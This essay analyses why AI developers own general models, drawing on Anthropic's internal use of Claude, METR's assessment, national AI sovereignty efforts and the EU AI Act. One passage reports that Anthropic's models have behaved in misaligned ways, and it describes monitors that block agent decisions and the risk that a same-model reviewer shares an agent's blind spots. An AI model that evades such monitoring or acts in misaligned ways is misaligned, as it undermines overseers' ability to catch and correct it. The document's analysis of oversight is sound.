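Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that buying something costs more than its price, because a firm also has to find a supplier, agree terms and check the result. Suppose a contractor charges $200 to fix a small software fault, and briefing the contractor and checking the work takes $300 of an engineer's time. If the fault costs the company only $250, nobody fixes it. If a model can do the job for $20 of computing and $75 of checking, the repair is worthwhile.

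Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of such work, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without the model the company would probably have lived with the errors. But a firm that rents Claude saves the same contractor fees. Coase's argument therefore explains why access to a general model is useful, but gives little reason to own one.

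Kenneth Arrow's 1975 model gives a reason for a manufacturer to own a supplier. The manufacturer learns later than its supplier how plentiful a raw material will be, so it may invest in the wrong equipment. It can get the information earlier by buying a supplier. Similarly, an AI developer knows when its next model will be ready, what it costs to run and where it fails, while its customers find out on release day or later.

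Dennis Carlton's 1979 paper is mainly about uncertainty, though El-Mhamdi and colleagues credit it with an account of transaction costs. A firm that can't be sure of getting an input when it needs it will make the quantity it is almost certain to use and buy the rest. A developer's engineers use a language model all day, so it is a natural input to supply in-house. In a shortage, the developer can also decide how much capacity to keep for its own staff, while its customers have to wait. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that demand for Anthropic's coding tool in spring 2026 caused frequent outages and a shortage of computing power.

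In Grossman and Hart's theory, whoever owns an asset decides everything the contract leaves out. The theory fits research best, because nobody can specify a discovery in a contract. The owner of a model can retrain it, relax a safeguard for one team or keep an old version running, while a customer has only the rights it negotiated. Ownership also has drawbacks. A supplier that no longer owns the asset has less reason to improve it, and engineers who may use only their employer's model cannot switch when a rival's is better. OpenAI's staff were testing Claude before Anthropic cut off their access, so even a leading developer had some use for a competitor's system.

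El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite evidence for these theories from older industries. They report support for Arrow and Carlton from chemical companies, and a study of Swiss electricity firms that found better-coordinated investment and lower financial risk after integration. They also note that changing conditions can make outsourcing the better choice. For AI developers, most of the evidence comes from one company, Anthropic.

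### What Claude does at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude, and ordinary software generated some of the rest. The table gives the earlier figures alongside later ones from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public.

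| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) | 90% (September 2026) | Anthropic |
| Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | 45 times (third quarter of 2026) | Anthropic |
| Staff estimates of their output, compared with having no AI | 4 times (March 2026) | About 12 times (October 2026) | The staff, in polls |
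| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Claude |

Other software companies have reported much lower shares of AI-written code, about 30% at Microsoft and a similar figure at Salesforce (Fortune, 2026). But Microsoft's figure dates from April 2025, when coding agents were much weaker, so the gap overstates the advantage of owning the model. An outside firm could also pay to use Claude and have it write 90% of its code.

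In the last row of the table, "leads" is the second-highest level on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic gives a task this rating when the AI completes most of it from a short instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude at least collaborates closely on more than 90% of the work, and that none of the work is fully autonomous. Vlădescu's *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (2026) explains that Anthropic made the index with three Claude agents. One found about 15,000 tasks in internal messages and documents, another investigated how staff had done them, and a third rated the AI's share. Claude therefore rated its own contribution, using records that may leave out the conversations in which people decided what to do.

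In Anthropic's tests of research skill, Claude is very strong at carrying out experiments and weaker at choosing them. In one test, Claude must speed up the training code for a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

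Another test used 129 moments that Anthropic chose because one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggested next step better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. A model with these results is useful as a second opinion but isn't ready to replace researchers.

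Claude has also run one research project nearly from start to finish, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic defined success as closing the performance gap between a model trained with poor supervision and one trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

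OpenAI made a similar claim about its own systems in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It said it had an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had still needed to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI took these measurements itself, as Anthropic did.

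### Why 45 times the code is not 45 times the research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to predict how much a faster component will speed up a whole system, and the same law applies to research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the researcher gets through 1.8 times as much work. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

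Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. His estimate assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. Economists commonly assume that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If the two count equally, output rises with the square root of the code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output.

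Readers of Kwa's post objected that engineers may test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. The later figures support this objection. By the square-root rule, 45 times as much code would mean 6.7 times as much output, but independent measurements from about the same time show far smaller gains. Part of the jump from 8 to 45 may also reflect a change in how Anthropic counts. Either way, lines of code are now a very poor guide to how much a developer gains.

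### An outside check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on how much a developer gains from its own models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to unreleased models' results, data on computing and staffing, and about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

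METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it regards that figure as very uncertain. If the figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would have sped up to only about 1.2 times its old pace.

The speed-up could be smaller than METR estimates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, which AI improves at fastest. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better. METR's estimate could also be too low if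 further automation compounds.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which is still much better than having only the company's word. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size and the wording of its questions. METR now also treats the staff's 12-fold estimate as very weak evidence.

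The 12-fold and twofold figures can both be right. By Amdahl's law, a 12-fold speed-up on 55% of the work gives a twofold speed-up overall. The staff would be describing the tasks that AI does well, and the benchmarks would reflect all the work, including experiments that take as long to run as before.

AI development still depends heavily on people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Anthropic's model helps its researchers work faster, but a developer that lost its best researchers couldn't carry on with the model alone.

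### Using a model before anyone else can

A developer doesn't have to sell its best model. The models behind the acceleration at Anthropic include three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. The Indian Express describes all three as unreleased. If so, Anthropic's staff may have had Model 2 for more than three months while customers had no access to it. The staff who gave the 12-fold estimate were using the most capable internal model. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Mythos 5.

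Access to one developer's work therefore has several levels. The public gets Fable, a few trusted organisations get the less restricted Mythos, and the developer's staff get whatever model comes next. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' distinction between owners and external users understates this difference, because the two groups may be using different systems.

Internal models also account for part of the measured speed-up. An earlier estimate, published with Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that outsiders don't have. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably think progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. A customer who plans around the public models may therefore underestimate the developer's lead.

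Rivals can narrow the lead, however, by training their own models on the answers of the developer's model. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms. These customers probably included rival laboratories that trained their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic can prevent this kind of distillation by keeping a model internal, but then it earns no revenue from selling it.

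### Many customers and one model

A developer that sells one model in many markets can survive losing any one of them. The number of organisations that spend $100,000 or more a year on Anthropic's products rose from under 1,000 in mid-2025 to almost 12,000 in mid-2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. New markets are also cheap to enter because the developer has already paid to train the model. Anthropic now sells a product called Claude Science to drug companies and runs its own drug-discovery programme. Research & Development World suspects that the programme exists mainly to impress those customers.

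Products that work together can make one another more valuable, which economists call a network effect. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of Microsoft 365, whose connected applications helped Microsoft sell its AI assistant. They list this effect as one reason for a software company to broaden its range, though critics say it is also one way such companies gain market power.

How much safety a developer gets from many markets depends on whether they fail together. If revenue in each of n equal markets varies by σ, and the ups and downs have a correlation of ρ, total revenue varies by

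σ · √((1 + (n − 1) · ρ) / n)

If a developer sells in ten markets and its revenue in each varies by 30%, its total revenue varies by about 9.5% if the markets are independent and by about 22% if the correlation between them is 0.5. Selling the same model everywhere raises the correlation, because a rival's better model threatens every product at once. Something like this may have happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew by 45%, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers who disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

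Anthropic also relies on a few companies for much of its revenue. In the first half of 2026, 48% of it came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The three companies bill the customer and keep a fee. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes them as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors, and warns that they could favour their own models. They can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, so here the supplier has Arrow's advantage.

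### What the developer still depends on

Anthropic has its own language model but rents most of the computing capacity the model runs on. Its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion. According to Hindustan Times, Google is due at least $114.5 billion by the end of 2033, Amazon $110 billion by the end of 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity.

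Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or 55% of its average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

Anthropic depends on its computing suppliers in the same sense that a hospital depends on the supplier of its chatbot. It buys from several suppliers, as a careful hospital would. Amazon holds roughly 9% of Anthropic and earns fees from selling Claude, so it would hurt itself by cutting the company off. But moving a training run from Google's chips to Nvidia's means adapting software, and every other large developer wants the same chips. Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers also limit its freedom if sales disappoint.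 A firm that runs a small specialised model on its own computer has none of these obligations, so it is more autonomous in this respect than the developer of a frontier model.

Owning the model gives no protection against governments either, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed.

A general model also brings a risk that separate tools would not, because one flaw can affect everything the developer sells and does internally. The first of the 88 risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have behaved in misaligned ways and may do so again. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those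 reached a person.

These checks are less useful if the checker has the same blind spots as the agent. Claude now reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it goes in. In a test on past incidents, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. But people had written much of that code, and the reviewer might miss more mistakes in code that Claude writes. Because frontier models share many errors, a rival's general model would probably be a less independent checker than one trained separately for that job.

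### Whether autonomy needs a single general system

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued for separate systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, starts from the observation that AI research consists of many tasks, such as collecting data, choosing a model's design, training it and testing the result. Developers can automate each task with a system that has a limited job and limited time and computing power. Better systems then help developers build the next ones faster.

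The crucial part is a service that develops new services. If a customer wants something that no existing system can do, this service builds one that can. The collection of services is then as general as any single machine could be, because it can take on any task that somebody can build a service for. No part of it needs long-term goals or control over the rest, and people still choose what to build. Drexler also thought that a system could have broad knowledge and still do one bounded task. A good translator, for instance, has to know a lot about the world.

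El-Mhamdi and colleagues could accept most of Drexler's view. By their definition, his collection of services is general if outsiders can ask it for anything, while each service is specialised. The owner would get its autonomy from having every service it needs, and a flaw in one service would not necessarily be present in the others. On Drexler's view, the organisation needs generality, but not necessarily in a single model.

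The essayist Gwern Branwen had attacked the idea behind such proposals three years earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He calls a system a "tool" if it gives people information and leaves the action to them, and an "agent" if it acts for itself. He argues first that having a person approve every step is slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its system act will beat one that doesn't. His second argument is that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and where to use its computing power, so it learns faster than a system that waits to be asked. He concludes that owners will turn tools into agents even if they know that tools are safer.

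Gwern's argument seriously weakens Drexler's hope that people will stay in charge of each step. It weakens the case for specialisation much less, because an agent can be narrow. A program that trades one kind of bond all day without asking anyone is an agent, and its owner could still combine it with hundreds of others. To show that autonomy needs one general system, Gwern would also have to show that a single agent works better than many narrow ones that pass work to each other. The losses at each handover, like those of the insurer with five tools in a row, are some evidence for this.

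Developments at Anthropic fit parts of both accounts. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is the direction Gwern predicted. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it automates its own research, which is the competitive pressure in Gwern's first argument. But people still set the goals, and the company assigns writing code, reviewing it and rating tasks to separate agents, much like the distinct services Drexler imagined.

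Unlike the services in Drexler's scheme, all three of these run on Claude. Training one model for all the jobs saves money, but the developer gives up the protection that separate systems would provide. A developer could recover some of that protection by keeping its general model for code and research and training a separate, narrower model to review and monitor that work. The developer would lose little autonomy because it would own both models, and the main cost would be building the second one.

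## What governments can do as buyers, regulators and developers

A government is by default an outside user of AI, like a hospital that rents a chatbot, but it can also pay for its own model and write rules for everyone who sells one. Britain, for example, has argued about which of these powers to use since June 2026, when it lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

### Britain after the suspension

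The suspension did little immediate damage in Britain because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, was more worried about such orders becoming routine. British companies that build on American models would then always be behind their American rivals, and American companies would have less reason to hire in London.

*Science diplomacy* (2026), which MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published on 7 July, contains a similar view. Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told the Commons that the order had proved "there is actually a kill switch", according to Beyond the Vote's record of the debate, *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). The government's existing "own-collaborate-access" framework separates technologies that Britain should own from those it can develop with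 partners or simply buy. Onwurah said the government applied it at too high a level to guide any actual decision.

The government had refused to list the technologies it wanted to control, citing national security. *Tech sovereignty*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the committee's reply that secrecy was unlikely to hide anything from Russia or China but was leaving British technology companies "in the dark".

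The committee also thought the American restrictions had exposed the weakness of "sovereignty as leverage", the idea that Britain needn't own every stage of AI production if it leads in something that others need, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) records a debate in March 2026 in which one speaker illustrated the idea by suggesting that if Britain led on protein folding, Google might be less inclined to "switch off ChatGPT" in a quarrel over Greenland. But ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, and Google already owns AlphaFold, the protein-folding system that its DeepMind subsidiary built in London.

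Britain's most plausible source of leverage is probably its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. But the institute was shut out of Anthropic's latest models in June, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*. The case for leverage applies the trade argument for specialisation to countries. Trade theory explains why both sides gain from exchange, but those gains don't guarantee that the other side will keep trading.

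### How much a cutoff would cost

In August 2026 the British government ordered an urgent estimate of what the economy would lose without new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, which cited the *Financial Times*. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade was due to finish it within weeks. The government doesn't appear to have published the result.

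The UK government forecasts that AI will add about £120 billion to the economy in 2030. iProUP's *Reino Unido recorta el impacto económico de la IA a u$s160.000 millones* (2026) gives the range as £55 billion to £140 billion and adds that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, considers the forecast extremely uncertain. Ministers had previously spent nearly two years quoting £400 billion, a figure from a report that Google commissioned (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*).

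If AI is worth £120 billion a year, losing all of it for 19 days would cost about £6.2 billion. If only the newest models disappeared and older ones did 95% of the work, the loss would be about £310 million. The loss in 2026 would be smaller, because fewer firms use AI than the government expects in 2030. But losses could exceed these figures if firms had reorganised around AI and couldn't quickly go back to their old methods.

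Britain has announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for sovereign AI. By the same figures, the total is about what five 19-day suspensions of the newest models would cost, or a quarter of the cost of losing all AI for 19 days. The spending is therefore poor insurance against a repeat of June 2026 but much better against a long or complete cutoff, provided that it pays for systems people could switch to.

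Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging. Anthropic couldn't block foreigners without blocking Americans too, so the order also hurt the country that issued it. Foreign users will lose this protection if developers learn to check nationality reliably. Martin also warned that the United States could still use access to AI as leverage.

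### Keeping access and building selectively

On 19 October the Council for Science and Technology, an independent body that advises the government, wrote to Narayan that Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer". CNA reports that the council wanted one person in government to take charge of AI sovereignty. The council also recommended investing in skills, data and computing, and testing AI systems in health, education and national security. Koopman (2026), in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, describes the letter as a call for urgent investment in British firms.

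The council advised Britain to keep its access to the most advanced foreign models while building some capabilities of its own. Al Bayan's *بريطانيا تخشى التحول إلى «زبون للذكاء الاصطناعي» وتسعى لبناء قدرات تقنية مستقلة* reports that the council rejected developing everything at home whatever it cost. The council suggested first surveying where Britain has an advantage, where it needs to build new capabilities and where secure access to foreign technology is enough.

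This is specialisation at the level of a country, and limited funding makes it hard to avoid. In June the government celebrated £6 billion of pledged investment in AI infrastructure, about 1% of the $700 billion that Hindustan Times expected four American companies to spend in 2026. Energy prices are a further handicap. OpenAI paused a British data-centre project in April, partly because industrial energy costs four times as much in Britain as in Texas.

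The council also proposed exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services. Training one to match the leading models could use up most of the £500 million fund and leave little for a successor. A smaller open-weight model would cost far less and be enough for many public services, though not for those that need the best available. In the private sector, the British company Cosine has already signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others to build a frontier model called Lumen Sovereign, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*. Cosine plans to train it on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that runs on American Nvidia chips.

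*UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre think scale alone is unlikely to produce the next breakthroughs. They expect these to come from a mix of techniques that includes specialised models. If they are right, a country with a small budget has more chances than the infrastructure figures suggest. Otherwise, Britain will need foreign models for the most demanding work, whatever else it builds.

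So far the spending mostly follows the selective approach. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, counts more than £700 million for AI in the autumn Budget. Over £415 million of this goes to AI security, compared with £140 million for sovereign AI. In December the government announced the first two contracts of a £180 million procurement programme, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Neither contract is for a frontier model. Arondite will help the armed forces run AI in difficult conditions, and Doubleword will try to make the state's computing cheaper.

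Companies in the procurement programme keep the intellectual property they create, which makes the programme more attractive to start-ups. This also means a foreign buyer could later acquire both a company and its technology, as Google did with DeepMind. The government could protect itself by reserving a permanent right to run and modify the software it has paid for.

Some of the new money increases Britain's dependence on American developers. The Budget created a £165 million programme to guard against biological threats from AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic will supply it with up to £200 million in model credits and access. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, had warned that Britain's deals with large technology companies gave it access without building its own capacity, and would likely lead to "managed dependence". Research on biological risks may require access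 to the most capable models, so the programme probably has no better option. But it should expect to lose that access in the kind of dispute it most needs to prepare for.

### Switzerland, South Korea and India

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a general-purpose language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data and methods. The developers aimed for openness and coverage of more than 1,000 languages, and the model was less capable than the best closed models at release. It suits a Swiss office that wants to summarise confidential letters on its own computers, but a team that needs a frontier coding agent will still have to rent one.

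In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to compete in building AI models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It promised them ₩530 billion (about $390 million) and planned to drop the weakest at intervals. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, partly because its model processed images with a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's weights are public, so Alibaba couldn't have taken the component back, and the rule against using such components did little to protect the supply of existing models. The rule's main benefit is that Korean engineers learn to build every part, which would matter if foreign developers stopped publishing new versions.

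India is paying for both general models and the computing behind them. Its IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.2 billion), and the government describes BharatGen as the country's first sovereign language model. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, notes that India has a large stock of data and a skilled workforce, but relies on imported AI chips and spends only 0.6% of GDP on research. Kapoor and Saad worry that India may be becoming more dependent on foreign AI despite the mission.

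The Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* criticises the mission for spreading money too widely in the hope of one breakthrough. It recommends that the state look beyond chips and language models and become good enough in one or more parts of the AI supply chain. India has done something like this in payments. ISAS cites the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a system for instant transfers between banks, as a case where low-cost Indian technology disrupted global incumbents. Google runs one of the largest UPI apps, but customers who leave it can use another app with the same bank account.

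UPI is probably the best template for a specialised national system. It does one thing that engineers can specify exactly, many companies connect to it on the same terms, and India controls the standard. A language model is much harder to treat this way because nobody can specify its job as exactly. Governments may therefore gain more from controlling the parts around the model, such as public data, tests and the interfaces that let departments change suppliers.

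None of the national models frees its country from foreign suppliers, because they are trained on imported chips. Brookings (2026) concludes that no country can separate itself entirely from the global foundations of AI. The share of a government's daily work that could continue on a national model if foreign suppliers left is a better measure of success than the model's launch or download count. A ministry could test this by using only the national model for a week and recording which tasks stopped.

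### Whether the EU AI Act favours general systems

Regulation can also push buyers towards one kind of system. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, the EU AI Act restricts some specialised systems more than general ones, but it mostly distinguishes between uses. The order in which its duties take effect currently puts more pressure on the developers of general models.

| System | Main rules | When they bite |
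|---|---|---|
| Tools for banned practices, such as social scoring | Nobody may sell or use them | Since February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, plus risk testing for the most powerful | Since August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | Risk management, data quality, human oversight and checks before sale | From December 2027 |
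| AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Similar to other high-risk uses | From August 2028 |
| Most other specialised tools, such as weather forecasting | Few or none | Not applicable |

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants therefore has another year to prepare, while the Commission can already act against developers of general-purpose models. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for such models.

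Once the postponed duties apply, the maker of a specialised tool will have the heavier burden for this kind of use. It will have to show how it manages risks, where its data came from and how a person can overrule the tool. The developer of a general chatbot must give information to companies that build on its model, but it doesn't have to prove that the chatbot ranks applicants fairly unless it offers the chatbot for that purpose.

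An employer who uses a general chatbot to rank applicants could take on the duties of a company that makes recruitment software. Wang and colleagues note that, under Article 25, a deployer who changes a system's purpose can legally become its provider. The employer would then have these duties without the knowledge of the training data needed to fulfil them. This gives careful employers a reason to buy the specialised tool, because its maker has already done the work of meeting those duties. But a careless employer may just paste the applications into a chatbot, which regulators will find much harder to detect than a product on sale for recruitment.

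The EU AI Act is lenient towards companies that adapt general models for ordinary uses. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes a general model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Fine-tuning rarely needs nearly that much. A company that fine-tunes a model to sort emails will probably have few duties, so the Act gives it no reason to prefer a general chatbot.

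### The case for different rules

Wang and colleagues argue that regulators should treat specialised and general-purpose AI differently because a rule works best when everything it covers can cause similar harm. Tools that score borrowers, rank applicants and screen tenants all make decisions about people, so one law can require all of them to give notice, explain their decisions and avoid discrimination. A general model can do those jobs too, but it can also write children's stories, legal documents and software, and the risks of a frightening story have little in common with those of insecure code.

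A rule for the model itself must therefore rely mostly on technical properties, such as the model's size or the computing used to train it. Wang and colleagues think these are poor guides to harm. A limit on computing could miss a bot that spreads false stories but took little computing to train, and it could catch a harmless climate model. Companies can also design their systems to avoid the limit. When the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that may carry equal or greater risks.

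Laws written for specialised tools can be a poor fit for general models. A New Mexico bill, for example, required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. The maker of a credit-scoring tool can list factors such as income and missed payments, but the developer of a language model has no comparable list.

Responsibility for harm is also harder to assign with general models. Courts usually hold a company liable only for harm it could have foreseen, which is why telephone makers aren't liable for crimes that people plan by phone. The maker of a specialised tool generally knows how its customers will use it, while the developer of a general model can't foresee most uses. Product law can sometimes separate a faulty component from the product around it, but fine-tuning changes the component, so a court has to work out which company's training caused the mistake. For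 a hospital with a medical tool built on another company's model, this could mean a longer and more expensive lawsuit.

Wang and colleagues would still allow rules based on technical properties if rules on use are impractical, if the danger is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and if the benefits outweigh the harm. Help with biological weapons might qualify, since punishing the user afterwards would be too late.

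Neither rules on individual uses nor a limit on computing would measure how much organisations depend on one supplier. If 10,000 organisations rely on one model, its withdrawal harms all of them at once, whatever they use it for. A health regulator would see only the effect on hospitals, and a bank regulator only the effect on banks. The total harm depends on how many important users the supplier has and how quickly they could replace it.

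Financial regulation already works roughly this way. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for banks since January 2025, requires them to have exit plans for technology that supports critical work. It also puts suppliers that many financial firms rely on under direct supervision. The same test would cover both a general model that runs half the country's call centres and a specialised scan reader that every hospital uses, so it wouldn't favour either kind of system. It also fits Wang and colleagues' preference for rules based on function and consequences.

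### Buying in a way that allows leaving

The British government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services, and Amazon and Microsoft may supply as much as 80% of them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). Onwurah complained that officials don't know exactly how dependent the government is. Buying British specialised tools doesn't solve this dependence if they all run in one American company's cloud. Before deciding how specialised its tools should be, a government should list what each one runs on, which takes little effort.

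The US Cloud Act, which MPs often cite as the danger, covers American authorities' demands for data. An order to withdraw a service would more likely rest on other powers, such as the export controls that stopped Fable 5. Storing data in Britain removes neither risk if an American company runs the servers.

An exit plan states who would replace a supplier, how long it would take and what data the buyer would need. The plan is of little use until someone has tested it. Britain's tax authority recently gave Amazon a ten-year contract worth £473 million. If testing an exit cost 2% of that, or about £9.5 million, the test would pay for itself if it won the authority a 2% discount on a renewal of the same size. Testing would also shorten any interruption.

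Leaving a large supplier can take much longer than governments expect. In 2020, France's health minister promised to stop hosting the country's national health data with Microsoft within two years, but France only replaced Microsoft with the French company Scaleway in April 2026. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has also moved from Microsoft to open-source software. These cases show that governments can leave, but not that the replacements are as good or cheap. European suppliers are also much smaller. The French cloud company OVHcloud had revenue of about €1 billion in 2025, while Amazon's cloud business had $128 billion.

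Portability rules require suppliers to hand over what customers need to switch. The best evidence that they work comes from mobile phones. Minjung Park found in 2011 that after American customers gained the right to keep their numbers, prices fell by nearly 7% for plans with the most minutes but only about 1% for the smallest plans. Heavy users had the most to gain from threatening to leave. But a phone number is easy to define and move, whereas a department that changes AI suppliers still has to test the new model, even if it can take all its data along.

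Governments can approve a second supplier more cheaply than a single firm can. If a security review costs £2 million and 40 departments share it, each pays £50,000. The saving depends on departments accepting one another's reviews. The second supplier should also be one whose service a US government order couldn't cut off.

Procurement rules don't stop a general developer from favouring its own products over those of specialists who rent its model, a practice called self-preference. Suppose a developer sells a finance assistant for $100 a month per user and charges a specialist $80 for the model use that a similar product needs. If the specialist has other costs of $30 per user and matches the $100 price, it loses $10 on every user. A competition authority could require the developer to set prices that let an efficient rival break even. Here, the developer would have to cut its price for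 model access to $70 or raise the price of its own assistant to $110.

A rule against self-preference could protect specialists at their customers' expense. It could also lead a developer to stop selling its best model to outsiders and use it only in its own products, which would leave specialists worse off. The rule therefore needs a matching duty to supply rivals with the same model on the same terms, and a regulator able to tell whether two versions of a model are the same. That would be difficult to enforce. Where several developers offer models of similar quality, a government may achieve more by blocking mergers between them, because a specialist that can change suppliers needs less protection from any one of them.
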